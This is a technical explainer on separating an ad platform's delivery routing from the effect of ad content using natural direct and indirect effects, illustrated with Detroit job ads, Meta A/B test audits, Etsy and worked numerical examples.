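# Separating a Deployed System's Own Routing from the Content It Was Given: Natural Direct and Indirect Effects

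## Why a test of content also tests the system that delivers it

In causal inference, natural direct and indirect effects divide the effect of a change into the part that works through an intermediate step and the part that does not. When an online platform delivers an advert, the intermediate step is the platform's selection of who sees it. That selection can make outcomes unequal between men and women, or between racial groups, before anyone reads the advert. Researchers have begun to ask whether the same method can separate the platform's share of such an inequality from the advert's.

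A recruitment campaign in Detroit shows how the effects of content and delivery get mixed. Braun and Schwartz (2024), in *Where A-B Testing Goes Wrong*, describe helping the city test job adverts on Facebook in the summer of 2018. One advert, for an officer in the domestic violence unit, ran with the same body text under two headlines: "Serve your community and keep Detroit safe" and "Advance your career and develop your skills". Facebook assigned users to one headline or the other at random, and the city did not ask for a particular mix of men and women. Yet women made up 52.9% of the people Facebook selected for the first headline and 49.7% for the second.

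That was the widest gap among six such pairs. In three of the six, the second headline reached slightly more women. Across all the jobs, the audiences were 50.1% and 49.4% female, a difference that is barely statistically significant. The job made a bigger difference than the headline. Adverts for a patrol officer, with a man in the foreground of the picture, reached an audience that was 47.4% female, compared with 52.2% for the domestic violence unit.

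Suppose more women had then applied under the first headline. It would be impossible to tell from the number of applications alone whether the words had persuaded them or Facebook had simply shown that headline to more women.

### How an auction picks the audience

An advertiser on Facebook or Instagram describes a target audience, for instance by age and place, and the platform picks who within that audience sees the advert. Meta's *Toward fairness in personalized ads* (2023) calls this second step delivery, and it is driven by machine learning. Each time a user is due to see an advert, the platform holds an auction among the advertisers whose audience includes that user. According to Instagram's help page, the advert with the highest total value score wins, even if another advertiser bid more. The score combines the advertiser's bid, an estimate of how likely the user is to take the action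 the advertiser wants, and a rating of the advert's quality.

An advert's wording can affect who sees it. In a simplified auction that ignores quality, an advert's score is the bid multiplied by the predicted response rate. The city bids $20 for each completed application form. For one user, the model predicts a 2% chance of a response to the first headline and a 1% chance for the second, so the two versions score 40 cents and 20 cents. If the best rival advert scores 30 cents, this user sees the job under the first headline and the rival's advert under the second. Across thousands of users, predicted responses vary with habits, and so indirectly with gender, so the two headlines reach different audiences although nobody requested this.

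The prediction can differ between headlines only because the model has some information about the advert itself. Meta (2025) lists an advert's format and creative (its picture and text) among the inputs to its advertising model GEM, along with age and location. By August 2026, GEM was used for advert recommendations across Facebook and Instagram, according to Meta (2026). As a result, the algorithm sends different versions in a test to different kinds of people, a pattern now usually known by the name the marketing scholar Garrett Johnson gave it, divergent delivery.

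### Potential outcomes, and a variable in between

Random assignment normally protects an experiment against this kind of confusion, but the protection has limits. Statisticians think of each person as having a potential outcome for each treatment the person might receive. A Detroit resident would either apply or not apply after seeing the first headline (treatment A), and would either apply or not apply after seeing the second (treatment B). The difference between those two outcomes is the effect of the headline on that person. Nobody can observe both outcomes, because the person gets only one treatment. But if a coin toss decides who gets which treatment, the two groups are alike on average in everything else, so the difference between their average outcomes estimates the average effect.

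Braun and Schwartz distinguish eligibility from exposure in a platform's A/B test, which compares two versions of a campaign. The platform randomly makes each user eligible for A or B, and the auction then determines which eligible users see an advert. Random assignment makes the two eligible groups alike, but the users who see A may still differ from those who see B.

The auction's selection is a mediator, a variable that the treatment changes and that in turn changes the outcome. Mediators in psychology are usually beliefs or moods, but Pal and Susarla (2026), in *Algorithm or Creative?*, point out that a mediator only has to lie on the causal path between treatment and outcome, and that a delivery algorithm does.

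Let A be the ordinary version of an advert and B the changed one. Let r be the version the system reads and c the version the person sees. The routing S is the system's decision about who gets shown what, and it depends on r. The outcome Y might be a click, an application, or whether a woman saw the job at all. Let m(r,c) be the mean outcome when the system reads r and people see c.

In an ordinary test, r and c change together because the advert that goes into the auction is also the advert that appears on the screen. The test therefore yields m(A,A) and m(B,B). If the averages run over everyone assigned to each group, the difference m(B,B) − m(A,A) is a valid causal effect, the total effect of switching versions on that platform. But it provides no information about m(B,A), the mean outcome if the system read the new version while people still saw the old one. Pal and Susarla propose adding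 a third experimental group to measure m(B,A).

Platforms report A/B results only for people who saw an advert. In those results, mixing the effect of the content with that of the delivery system can make the answer misleading, not just unclear. Braun and Schwartz construct an example with two types of user, Poets and Quants, and two adverts, one heavy on words and one on numbers. In their example, lift is the extra response that seeing an advert produces.

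| | Words advert | Numbers advert |
|---|---|---|
| Lift among Poets | 12 | 8 |
| Lift among Quants | 31 | 29 |
| Quants as a share of those reached | 42% | 74% |
| Average lift in the test | 20 | 24 |
| Average lift if Quants were 57% of both audiences | 23 | 20 |

The Words advert works better than the Numbers advert on both Poets and Quants, but it loses the test because the algorithm sent the Numbers advert mostly to Quants, who respond more to both adverts. An experimenter who could see the types would spot the reversal, but the platform does not disclose them. Facebook did break down the Detroit results by gender, so Braun and Schwartz could in principle have reweighted the figures to even out men and women. That would have corrected the gender imbalance but left every other difference between the audiences in place.

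The size of the error in the comparison depends on how users differ in their responses. In Braun and Schwartz's simulations, divergent delivery caused no distortion when all users responded alike to a given advert. The distortion grew when one type of user responded much more than the other, and when each type also responded best to a different advert.

### How common it is

The Detroit adverts were one campaign, whose audiences were compared by gender. For *Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments*, Burtch, Moakler and colleagues (2025) had much more data: 181,890 A/B tests that advertisers ran on Meta's platforms in the spring of 2025. They checked whether the audiences within each test matched on 86 characteristics. Fourteen were facts such as age band, gender and number of friends. The other 72 were the dimensions of Meta's user embedding, a list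 of numbers that summarises what Meta knows about a person and that its systems use to rank adverts.

If delivery had been even, about 5% of the statistical comparisons would have been significant at the 5% level by chance, but 25% were. Standardised differences divide the gap between two audiences' averages by the spread of the characteristic, and 22% of them exceeded 0.2, a common threshold for a difference that matters. The embedding dimensions exceeded this threshold more often than the familiar characteristics did (24% against 14%), so an advertiser who checks only age and gender would underestimate the imbalance.

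For contrast, Burtch and colleagues examined 3,204 lift tests, which compare people eligible for a campaign with a control group from whom Meta withholds it. Only 0.16% of standardised differences in the lift tests exceeded 0.2, and 5% of results were significant, the rate expected by chance. The contrast with the 22% of differences that exceeded 0.2 in A/B tests probably somewhat overstates the advantage of lift tests. Some of the A/B tests had as few as 30 sampled impressions (single showings of an advert) per version, and groups that small often differ by a fifth of a standard deviation by chance, whereas the lift tests averaged nearly five million users each. The significance tests account for sample size, so the gap between 25% significant results in A/B tests and 5% in lift tests is more reliable.

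Lift tests have a good record, but that doesn't make them suitable for comparing two wordings. Each wording's lift is valid for the audience it reached, but the audiences still differ. The Detroit test had lift-test control groups for every advert, and the adverts still reached different audiences.

Many of the 181,890 tests compared campaigns with different budgets or target audiences, which would make their audiences differ whatever the adverts contained. So Burtch and colleagues narrowed the sample to 46,912 tests in which both versions had the same goal, audience, budget and bidding, but the imbalance remained. Among tests where the advertiser wanted conversions, such as purchases, 32% of comparisons were significant, compared with 18% among the 612 tests where the advertiser wanted awareness. This difference is consistent with how the auction works. A conversion goal directs the system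 towards the people most likely to act, while an awareness goal directs it towards as many people as possible, so predicted response matters less.

Burtch and colleagues then narrowed the sample to awareness tests with a single still image per version and roughly one showing per person. Only three tests in the sample qualified. They found 17 more by searching two more years of data, and one of them had run another test that met the same criteria, with placement restricted by hand to the Facebook news feed. None of these 21 tests showed clear signs of uneven delivery, though about 3% of the embedding differences in the group of 17 still exceeded 0.2. The researchers caution that no configuration guarantees balance.

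Braun and Schwartz, writing a year earlier, had called claims of this sort conjecture at best. They pointed to an attempt by Davide Orazi and Allen Johnston, who chose a similar goal and still got audiences that differed by age and gender. Burtch and colleagues attribute that failure to a setting that let Meta choose where each advert appeared. Donati and Song (2026), in *The Influence of the Vocal Few*, followed and extended the recipe in a Facebook experiment on comment sections that reached about a million people. They found their groups balanced on age and gender, but outsiders cannot check the embedding.

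Four of the Burtch study's five authors work for Meta, one of them part-time, and three own stock in the company. Nobody could have measured the embedding without those jobs, but the jobs also give them an interest in how the finding sounds. They present divergent delivery as intentional and useful.

### Who needs the parts separated

A test that measures the advert and the platform's routing together is useful to many advertisers, because a buyer who plans to run the winning advert on the same platform will get the platform's routing along with it. Burtch and colleagues put this reading first, and Braun and Schwartz agree with it, provided the algorithm does not change between the test and the campaign.

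The problem arises when someone applies the result outside the platform. Braun and Schwartz report that the analytics team of one Fortune 500 company tests creative ideas online and applies the answers to television, where no algorithm will find the right viewers for each version. Academics who use adverts to test theories of persuasion have the same problem, and Boegershausen, Cornil and colleagues (2025), in *On the persistent mischaracterization of Google and Facebook A/B tests*, object that such studies lack true random assignment of adverts to consumers. Platforms have little reason to accommodate these users, since they sell the matching of adverts to people. An insider at one large platform recalled hearing that turning off divergent delivery for tests would take two to three years of engineering work.

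Auditors also need the separation because they want to measure the routing as it ordinarily runs, and a test that follows the Burtch recipe suppresses the behaviour they are looking for. *Auditing for Racial Discrimination in the Delivery of Education Ads* (2024) ran paired adverts for schools whose students differ in racial make-up, kept the pictures neutral, and attributed the racial skew it measured to Meta's delivery algorithm. Neutral pictures make that attribution easier, but real adverts are seldom neutral. In the field experiment reported in *Race Discrimination in Internet Advertising* (2024), 34,419 Instagram users saw one of 24 adverts whose images varied in skin tone and cropping, and the share of women among viewers ranged from 39% for one kind of image to 84% for another. The researchers acknowledged that any bias in the results might come from users' choices, from Meta's decisions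 about whom to serve, or from both.

A regulator looking at Detroit's adverts would face the same difficulty. If one headline brought in fewer women, the total effect m(B,B) − m(A,A) would combine the effect of the city's wording with the effect of Facebook's choice of readers. The regulator couldn't tell from that total alone how much of the difference Facebook's system caused.

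## Natural direct and indirect effects

To measure the part of a difference that Facebook's system caused, the regulator must first define that part, which requires letting the headline and the routing change separately. Version A is the headline about serving the community, and version B is the one about advancing a career. Let Y(c,s) be one person's outcome when the person gets content c and routing s, and let S(r) be the routing this person gets when the system reads version r. In the simplest case, S is 1 if Facebook shows the person the job and 0 if it doesn't, and Y is 1 if the person applies and 0 otherwise. The mean outcome m(r,c) is E[Y(c,S(r))], where E is the average over everyone eligible for the advert.

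### From fixed routing to natural routing

In this notation, the total effect m(B,B) − m(A,A) is E[Y(B,S(B))] − E[Y(A,S(A))]. This is the rise in applications when the city switches to the career headline and Facebook's auction changes the audience in response.

The controlled direct effect sets the routing to a single value s for everyone:

CDE(s) = E[Y(B,s)] − E[Y(A,s)].

With s = 1, the controlled direct effect is the number of extra applications the career headline would bring if every eligible user saw the job. With s = 0 it is zero, because nobody sees either headline. A city that posts a leaflet to every household would want the figure for s = 1. That figure is less useful for a Facebook campaign, which reaches only some of the eligible users, and different ones under each headline.

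Fixing variables also gives no way to define the effect of the routing itself. An experimenter can fix the routing so that it doesn't respond to the headline. But the computer scientist Pearl (2001) explains in *Direct and Indirect Effects* that no variable can be fixed to stop the headline from directly affecting its reader. For this reason, Pearl had called the indirect effect "void of operational meaning" in his textbook a year earlier.

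Natural effects avoid the problem by giving each person the routing that he or she would have had under one of the versions. In Pearl's definition, the natural direct effect is

E[Y(B,S(A))] − E[Y(A,S(A))] = m(A,B) − m(A,A).

This is the rise in applications if Facebook picked its audience for the community headline and those people read the career headline instead. The natural indirect effect is

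E[Y(A,S(B))] − E[Y(A,S(A))] = m(B,A) − m(A,A).

Here Facebook picks the audience it would pick for the career headline, but those people read the community headline. Pearl illustrates the two effects with a firm and its competitor. The firm needs the natural direct effect of a decision to judge whether to conceal it from the competitor, and the natural indirect effect to judge whether to bluff by making the competitor believe in a decision the firm hasn't carried out. In the job campaign, Facebook's auction plays the competitor's role.

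The controlled and natural direct effects can differ even for one person. Suppose Facebook would show a certain woman the job only under the career headline, and she would apply only after reading that headline. Switching from the old headline to the career headline makes her apply, so the total effect on her is 1. Her controlled direct effect with s = 1 is also 1. But her natural direct effect is 0, because under the old routing she never sees the job. Her natural indirect effect is also 0, because under the new routing she sees the job with the old headline and doesn't apply. Pearl describes a similar case, in which a patient takes aspirin only when treated with a drug that works only alongside aspirin.

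Before these effects were called "natural", the epidemiologists Robins and Greenland (1992), in *Identifiability and exchangeability for direct and indirect effects*, studied how to separate an exposure's direct effect on disease from its effect through an intermediate variable. They used "pure" direct effect for what Pearl later called the natural direct effect, and they paired each pure effect with a "total" one. Both sets of terms are still used, and *Causal mediation analysis with one or multiple mediators* (2025) also lists a third, in which pure effects are effects "on the unexposed" and total effects are effects "on the exposed".

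### An outcome that nobody in the test has

Y(A,S(B)) is a person's response to the community headline, given the routing they would have had under the career headline. Robins, Richardson and Shpitser (2021), in *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis*, call such a quantity cross-world because it assigns two different values to the same treatment. To learn a user's routing under B, an experimenter has to enter B in the auction, and in an ordinary test that user then can't see A.

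Random assignment fills this gap for the total effect, but it can't supply the average of Y(A,S(B)). People assigned to A have the outcome Y(A,S(A)) and people assigned to B have Y(B,S(B)), so nobody in the experiment has the mixed outcome, as Imai, Tingley and Yamamoto (2013) point out in *Experimental designs for identifying causal mechanisms*.

Some invented figures show how much this leaves open. Suppose 1,000 users are eligible for each headline, and Facebook shows the job to 100 of them. Under the community headline, all 100 are experienced workers, and 10 apply. Under the career headline, 50 are experienced workers and 50 are recent graduates, and 6 of the experienced workers and 16 of the graduates apply. In applications per thousand eligible users, m(A,A) is 10 and m(B,B) is 22.

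To find m(B,A), the city needs to know how many of the people who read the career headline would have applied after reading the community one. For the 50 experienced workers, a reasonable guess is the 10% rate from the other group, which gives 5 applications. For the 50 graduates, the city has no rate to use, because no graduate saw the community headline. Anywhere from none to all of them might have applied, so m(B,A) could be anything from 5 to 55, and the natural indirect effect anything from −5 to 45.

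Imai and colleagues worked out the range of indirect effects compatible with random assignment of the treatment alone, for a binary mediator and outcome. The range always includes zero, so a bigger test would not even settle whether the routing raised or lowered applications.

More elaborate experiments have the same problem. Robins and Greenland concluded that a crossover trial, in which each person receives both treatments in turn, can't separate the effects without special assumptions. At best, the city would learn each user's routing and response under both headlines, but a graduate who sees the job only under the career headline would still never read the community one. Robins and Greenland also found that assigning both the exposure and the intermediate variable at random fails when the two interact. In the job campaign, such a trial would measure how graduates in general respond to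 the community headline, but m(B,A) depends on the particular graduates the auction would pick.

Analysts usually fill the gap by assuming that a person's routing under one version is unrelated to how that person would respond to the other, at least among people with the same measured characteristics. *Insights into the "cross-world" independence assumption of causal mediation analysis* (Andrews and Didelez, 2020) says that nobody can verify this assumption, even in principle, without relying on others that are just as problematic.

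A delivery system is easier to experiment on than a patient's aspirin habit. The system reads a file and the person reads a screen, so an experimenter may be able to give the system one version and the person another. If that works, the city can measure m(B,A) directly as the average in an extra arm with signal B and shown content A.

### One total, two splits

If the city ran that extra arm, and also a fourth arm in which the system read the community headline while people saw the career one, it would have all four means.

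| | People see A | People see B |
|---|---|---|
| System reads A | 10 | 12 |
| System reads B | 14 | 22 |

The total effect is 22 − 10 = 12. To split it, we move from the top left of the table to the bottom right in two steps, and there are two ways to do this.

| | Routing | Content | Routing's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing changes first | 14 − 10 = 4 | 22 − 14 = 8 | one third |
| Content changes first | 22 − 12 = 10 | 12 − 10 = 2 | five sixths |

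Both rows add up to 12. They differ because the career headline and the new routing do more together than the sum of what each does alone. This surplus is the interaction:

m(B,B) − m(B,A) − m(A,B) + m(A,A) = 22 − 14 − 12 + 10 = 6.

In the invented campaign, the extra arm supplies the missing application rate for graduates shown the community headline, which is 18%. The career headline raises that rate to 32%, but raises the rate among experienced workers only from 10% to 12%. Facebook's new routing moves 50 showings from experienced workers to graduates, so the change of headline adds 14 percentage points instead of 2 for each of those showings. The extra 12 points over 50 showings account for the six applications, which depend on both the new headline and the new routing.

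So the statements that routing caused a third of the rise and that it caused five sixths can both be correct. The city can't use more data to choose between them, because it already knows all four means and both calculations are accurate. *Extracting Mechanisms from Heterogeneous Effects* (2024) notes that the splits agree only when the interaction is zero. If m(A,B) had been 18, either order would have given 4 for routing and 8 for content.

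At the other extreme, the whole effect can be interaction. *Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* repeats an example from Pearl and the science writer Dana Mackenzie, in which a drug activates a protein in the body and then attacks the disease together with it. Neither the drug nor the activated protein works alone, so the direct and indirect effects are both zero even though the drug works. The same is true of the woman who applies only if both the routing and the headline change. Her application is credited entirely to whichever changes second, the routing or the content.

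In Robins and Greenland's terms, the part that changes first has a pure effect, and the part that changes second has a total effect, which includes the interaction. One split in the table therefore combines the pure indirect effect (4) with the total direct effect (8), and the other combines the pure direct effect (2) with the total indirect effect (10). Pearl's natural direct and indirect effects are both pure, so they are 2 and 4 and leave 6 of the 12 unexplained. Pearl recovers the full 12 with a theorem that the total effect equals the natural indirect effect minus the natural direct effect of the reverse switch. Going back from B to A while keeping the routing as it was under B changes applications by 14 − 22 = −8, so the total effect is 4 − (−8) = 12.

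Later writers have used "natural" for different pairs of direct and indirect effects, so the same campaign can produce different "natural" effects depending on whose definitions an analyst follows.

| Definitions used by | Natural direct effect | Natural indirect effect | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pearl | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Andrews and Didelez | 2 | 10 | 12 |
| Pal and Susarla | 8 | 4 | 12 |

The single extra arm that Pal and Susarla propose gives the split in which routing changes first, with 4 for routing and 8 for content. The other split needs m(A,B), which this arm doesn't measure. Without it, an experimenter who has measured 10, 14 and 22 can't tell whether the order matters. If m(A,B) is 18, the order makes no difference, but if it is 12, routing's share could be anywhere from a third to five sixths, depending on the convention.

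### Handling the interaction

Reporting both orders is the most cautious option. *The positivity assumption in causal mediation analyses* (2026) treats the two splits as equally valid. Each corresponds to something the city could do, so the figure to use depends on which plan is being considered. If the city entered the career headline in the auction but still showed people the community one, applications would rise from 10 to 14. If it showed people the career headline but hid it from the auction, applications would fall from 22 to 12.

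Many people who ask for routing's share, however, have no such plan and want one number. One order is also harder to estimate than the other. Suppose an analyst has only the ordinary two-arm test but knows which users are graduates. Experienced workers in the career group applied at a rate of 12%, so an audience of 100 experienced workers would have produced 12 applications. That gives m(A,B), provided the two headlines reached similar experienced workers. The analyst can't get m(B,A) this way because no graduate saw the community headline. *The positivity assumption in causal mediation analyses* describes the general problem, which arises when a value of the mediator occurs in one group but never in the other. As a result, the analyst here would report that routing caused five sixths of the rise, while someone who ran Pal and Susarla's three arms on the same campaign would report one third.

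Another option is to report the interaction separately, giving 4 for routing alone, 2 for content alone, and 6 for the interaction. Ikram and VanderWeele (2015), in *A proposed clinical and biological interpretation of mediated interaction*, argue that the interaction term can carry important information in medicine, although analysts often treat it as a nuisance. In the job campaign, the city can also learn from this term that the career headline and the graduate audience suit each other.

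But the three lines still depend on the starting point. Starting from B, undoing the routing alone loses 10 applications and undoing the headline alone loses 8. Together that is 18, which is 6 more than the 12 lost by undoing both. The interaction that was added to the separate effects when starting from the other end must therefore be subtracted when starting from B.

Even the size of the interaction term depends on the definition. The four-way split that Ikram and VanderWeele discuss measures the controlled direct effect at a chosen value of the mediator. If that value is "not shown", an advert's controlled direct effect is 0. The 2 applications that the headline gains among the original audience then count as a second kind of interaction, because a headline has no effect unless someone sees it. Lee (2024), in *Direct, indirect, and interaction effects based on principal stratification*,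 prefers to merge the two kinds, which would give the job campaign a direct effect of 0, an indirect effect of 4 and an interaction of 8.

Lee calls the existence of two rival splits a "glaring problem" and prefers the one in which the mediator changes first. Lee sorts people by the mediator value they would have under each treatment, then attributes interaction only to those who would have the mediator switched on when treated, which for an advert means those who would see the job under B. On this view, the split with 4 for routing and 8 for content is better because all the interaction is in the 8. Lee concedes that the preference reverses if treatment and control are swapped. In a drug trial it is usually obvious which is which, but Detroit was testing two headlines and could have called either one A.

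Averaging the two orders removes the dependence on the starting point. Routing's average is (4 + 10)/2 = 7 and content's is (8 + 2)/2 = 5, so routing's share is 7/12 whichever headline comes first. This method applies the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint gain among the players who produced it. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) uses such averages to divide each input's influence on a model's prediction into direct and indirect parts. *Estimating Treatment Effects Through Intermediate-Event Pathways with Multi-State Data* (2026) applies the same rule to treatments that act through several intermediate events.

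Bluffing the auction changes applications by 4, and concealment changes them by 10. Nothing the city could do with the routing would change them by 7, the average of the two. The average gives each part half of the interaction because that seems fair, and no fact about the campaign supports an equal split over any other.

The rule's results also depend on how the analyst counts the parts. Suppose version B changed the picture as well as the headline, and the six extra applications appear only when routing, headline and picture all change. An analyst who counts headline and picture as separate parts divides the six by three instead of two. Routing's figure drops from 7 to 6, although the four means are the same as before. A finer breakdown also needs more information, because each added part doubles the number of combinations. *Estimating Treatment Effects Through Intermediate-Event Pathways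 with Multi-State Data* needed estimates for 128 combinations to handle seven parts in its analysis of the LEADER clinical trial.

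## Sequential ignorability and why learned policies violate it

Few advertisers run an extra arm, so an analyst usually has to infer m(B,A), the outcome with the new routing and the old content, from an ordinary two-arm test. This inference usually relies on sequential ignorability, the assumption that the version each person gets is as good as random, and that the routing is too, given the version and some measured background facts. Randomising the version satisfies the first part. The second part is harder to justify because a delivery system such as Facebook's picks people by a learned policy, a rule fitted to past behaviour, usually to maximise a predicted response such as clicks.

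### The assumption and the formula it allows

Imai, Keele and Yamamoto (2010), in *Identification, Inference and Sensitivity Analysis for Causal Mediation Effects*, stated the assumption formally. Let V be the version the test gives a person, and let X be background facts from before the test, such as age and gender. The assumption has three parts:

1. The version is as good as random. Given X, V is independent of every Y(c,s) and S(r).
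2. The routing is as good as random. Among people with V = r and the same X, S(r) is independent of Y(c,s), for every combination of r, c and s.
3. There is overlap. At every value of X, both versions have a probability above zero, and so does every routing under each version.

The condition on routing covers mixed combinations of r and c as well as matching ones. For example, among people in group B, whether Facebook shows someone the job must be unrelated to how that person would have responded to headline A.

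If all three parts hold, the analyst can calculate m(B,A) from the two-arm test with what Pearl called the mediation formula:

m(B,A) = Σx Pr(X = x) Σs E[Y | V = A, S = s, X = x] × Pr(S = s | V = B, X = x).

The formula combines group A's response rates with group B's routing. Each step of its derivation applies among people who share the same background facts. By definition, m(B,A) averages Y(A,s) over the people whose routing under B is s. Routing under B is unrelated to the response to A, so the average of Y(A,s) is the same among those people as among everyone. Routing under A is also unrelated to the response to A, so that average equals the observed response rate of the people in group A who had routing s.

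### Selection on traits the analyst can't see

An invented example shows what happens when the condition on routing fails. Suppose 800 women are eligible for each version of an advert. Half are frequent clickers, who have a 10% chance of clicking if they see it, and half are rare clickers, who have a 2% chance. The wording doesn't change either group's chance of clicking. The system shows each version to 400 women, but something in version B leads it to favour the frequent clickers.

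| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent clickers who see it | 200 | 300 |
| Rare clickers who see it | 200 | 100 |
| Clicks | 20 + 4 = 24 | 30 + 2 = 32 |
| Click rate | 6% | 8% |

All eight extra clicks come from the routing. Suppose the analyst knows only that the viewers are women. The response rate to version A is 6%, and the system showed version B to 400 women, so the formula gives 400 × 6% = 24 clicks for m(B,A), the same as m(A,A). The analyst concludes that routing contributed nothing and that the new wording raised the click rate by two percentage points. Adjusting for gender doesn't help, because the system favored frequent clickers among the women. If the analyst could also tell frequent clickers from rare ones, the formula would give 300 × 10% + 100 × 2% = 32 clicks, and the analyst would correctly attribute all eight extra clicks to routing.

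A common shortcut is to add the audience to a regression as a control:

Y = α + βV + γS + ε,

where V is now 1 for version B and 0 for version A, and β is supposed to be the effect of the content. Pal and Susarla warn that β is biased even when the test assigns V at random, because the treatment itself changes S. In the example, β comes out at 0.01, or eight clicks per 800 eligible women, although the true effect of the content is zero. Random assignment put 400 frequent clickers in each group of 800. Holding the routing fixed means comparing women who saw A with women who saw B, and frequent clickers make up half of the first group and three quarters of the second. The control variable has undone the balance that randomisation created.

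Imai and colleagues proved that the regression, which the psychologists Baron and Kenny popularized in 1986, gives the right direct and indirect effects if sequential ignorability holds, the relationships are linear, and content and routing don't interact. So the objection to using it in advertising is an objection to assuming sequential ignorability.

The bias can also give the content's effect the wrong sign. If version B's wording cut both click rates by one point, to 9% and 1%, version B would get 27 + 1 = 28 clicks. The routing would have added eight clicks and the wording would have removed four, but the analyst who sees only gender would report that the wording added four.

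In most mediation studies, a hidden trait that affects both the mediator and the outcome does so by accident. Imai and colleagues reanalyse an experiment in which 136 students watched one of two news reports about a Ku Klux Klan rally, one presenting it as a matter of free speech and the other as a threat to public order. The experiment tested whether the reports affected tolerance of the Klan by changing how much the students cared about public order. Conservative students might have cared more about public order and also been more sympathetic to the Klan. That link would have violated sequential ignorability, but nobody designed the experiment to produce it.

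A delivery system's designers want such a link, since they train the system to find people who will respond. The error grows as the system gets better at this. If the system in the example had found only frequent clickers for version B, the click rate would have been 10%, and the analyst would have credited the wording with four percentage points instead of two.

Athey, Imbens and Ji (2026), in *Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms*, derive the size of this error in a linear model. They consider a recommender that matches content to users partly on a trait ξ that the analyst can't observe. If the analyst regresses the outcome on a feature of the content and controls for the observed traits, the error is

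ψ × Cov(v, ξ) / Var(v),

where ψ is the effect of the hidden trait on the outcome and v is the part of the content feature that the observed traits don't predict. The error disappears only if the trait has no effect on the outcome or the recommender doesn't sort on it. A larger sample doesn't reduce it.

Extra background facts help to the extent that they capture what the system selects on. Meta's A/B tests showed that audiences can differ in ways that age and gender don't capture.

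### Search clicks at Etsy

The online marketplace Etsy was early to apply mediation analysis to its own tests, and it had few background variables to control for. Yin and Hong (2019), in *The Identification and Estimation of Direct and Indirect Effects in A/B Tests*, describe a test of a new recommendation module. Clicks on recommendations rose by 28%, but the share of users who bought something rose by only 0.22%, not a statistically significant change. Clicks on ordinary search results fell by 1.4%. Yin and Hong suspected that good recommendations were replacing searches, and that the lost searches were hiding the module's benefit.

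The mediator here was the users' own behaviour, namely the number of search results they clicked. Yin and Hong estimated a direct effect on purchases of +0.50% and an indirect effect through search of −0.28%, both statistically significant. Etsy launched the new module and decided to work on its search.

Etsy has hundreds of pages and modules, and a new recommendation module can change what people do on many of them. It might change how often people visit a category page, and those visits might lead to both more searching (the mediator) and more buying (the outcome). Sequential ignorability assumes there are no such intermediate confounders, which are variables that the treatment affects and that affect both the mediator and the outcome. Imai and colleagues point out that measuring them isn't enough to make the formula work. To calculate a natural effect, the analyst would need to know how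 a person's category visits under the old module relate to the same person's visits under the new one, but can observe only one of the two in a test.

Yin and Hong solve this by redefining the effects. Their generalised indirect effect covers every route from the new module to purchases that passes through search clicks, including routes that also pass through other pages. Their generalised direct effect covers the rest. They assume that all relationships are linear and that each kind of behaviour is as good as random, given the version and the behaviour that came before it. They present a proof that, under these assumptions, two simple regressions recover both effects, even if Etsy measures none of the other pages.

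It's hard to see how this can work when an unmeasured page comes before the search. If category visits raise both search clicks and purchases, people who click on more search results will buy more even if those clicks have no effect. The regression of purchases on search clicks would then count the effect of the category page as an effect of search. Yin and Hong note that the unexplained parts of their two equations are correlated when such pages exist, which normally biases the coefficient on search clicks.

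Keen shoppers create the same problem, since someone who came to Etsy to buy a lamp will probably search more and buy more. Etsy lets people buy without an account and often doesn't know their age or gender, let alone how keen they are. Yin and Hong call the assumption unverifiable and leave a sensitivity analysis for their version to future research.

If half of the apparent effect of search clicks on purchases is due to keen shoppers and unmeasured pages, the indirect effect shrinks from −0.28% to roughly −0.14%. The total effect stays at +0.22%, so the direct effect falls from +0.50% to roughly +0.36%, which would probably no longer be statistically significant. Etsy may still have interpreted the test correctly, but the test alone couldn't confirm that.

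### When the analyst has everything the system reads

Suppose Facebook addressed the problem of hidden traits by giving the analyst every input to its auction, including the full user embedding and the rival bids. If the highest score always wins, these inputs and the version completely determine the routing, so among people in the same group with identical inputs, either everyone sees the advert or nobody does.

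The condition that routing is as good as random then holds trivially, because something that never varies can't be related to anything else, but overlap fails. To calculate m(B,A), the analyst needs to know how each person the system would pick under B would respond to A, and the answer depends on which of four kinds of person they are.

| Who would see the advert | What m(B,A) requires | Can the test supply it? |
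|---|---|---|
| Nobody under either version | Response without seeing the advert | Yes, it is zero |
| People picked only under A | Response without seeing the advert | Yes, it is zero |
| People picked under both | Response to A | Yes, from group A |
| People picked only under B | Response to A | No, nobody like them in group A saw it |

The missing responses are those of the people the new routing brings in, and only those people can make the natural indirect effect positive. In the job campaign, they were the recent graduates.

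An analyst can restore overlap by using coarser facts. If X is only age and gender, every category will include people who saw version A, but hidden differences within each category come back. The analyst could also fit a statistical model and extrapolate from the people who saw A to those who didn't, but the result would depend on the model where there are no data to check it.

Luo, Zhuang and colleagues (2023) note in *A Survey on Causal Inference for Recommendation* that data can reveal a failure of overlap but can't test ignorability. As the analyst adds more facts, they can therefore see which categories are empty, but not how much confounding remains.

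Real auctions do leave some variation, since the same user may see an advert at noon and miss it at one o'clock because a rival has raised its bid. An analyst could use such changes if they were unrelated to how the user would respond. That may be true when a rival's budget runs out at a random moment, but it's less plausible when rivals bid more for people in the mood to buy.

### Confounding that no experiment on the routing can reveal

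A platform could check for hidden traits by routing users at random. In the click example, it could show version B to 400 randomly chosen women. Their click rate would be 6%, compared with 8% under the learned policy, and the gap would show that the policy had selected women on a hidden trait that affects clicks. Finding no gap would not guarantee that the mediation formula is safe to use.

Robins and colleagues use two hypothetical studies of river blindness to show that this conclusion is wrong. The first is a trial in which researchers randomly assign patients to receive the drug ivermectin. In the second, researchers only observe people in the same area, some of whom buy the drug from local shops. The drug can set off an immune reaction that damages the eyes. Patients in the trial can have this reaction treated at a clinic, but people outside the trial can't.

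In this example, the treatment is being in the trial, which gives access to the clinic. The mediator is taking the drug, and the outcome is poor vision. The natural direct effect is the difference the clinic would make if people took the drug exactly as they do outside the trial.

Suppose half of all people are willing to take whatever medical treatment is available, and the other half avoid treatment. Outside the trial, the willing half buy the drug and the others don't. The drug harms the eyes of 20% of those who take it without using the clinic, and only willing people use the clinic.

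Out of 100 people outside the trial, 50 take the drug and 10 suffer damage. In the trial, the drug goes equally to people who are willing to use a clinic and people who are not. The clinic prevents damage in the willing ones, so 10% of those who take the drug in the trial suffer damage. The formula combines this rate with the drug use outside the trial, which gives 50 × 10% = 5 cases, so the clinic appears to prevent 5 of the 10. But the 50 people who take the drug outside the trial are all willing to use a clinic, so it would prevent all 10 cases.

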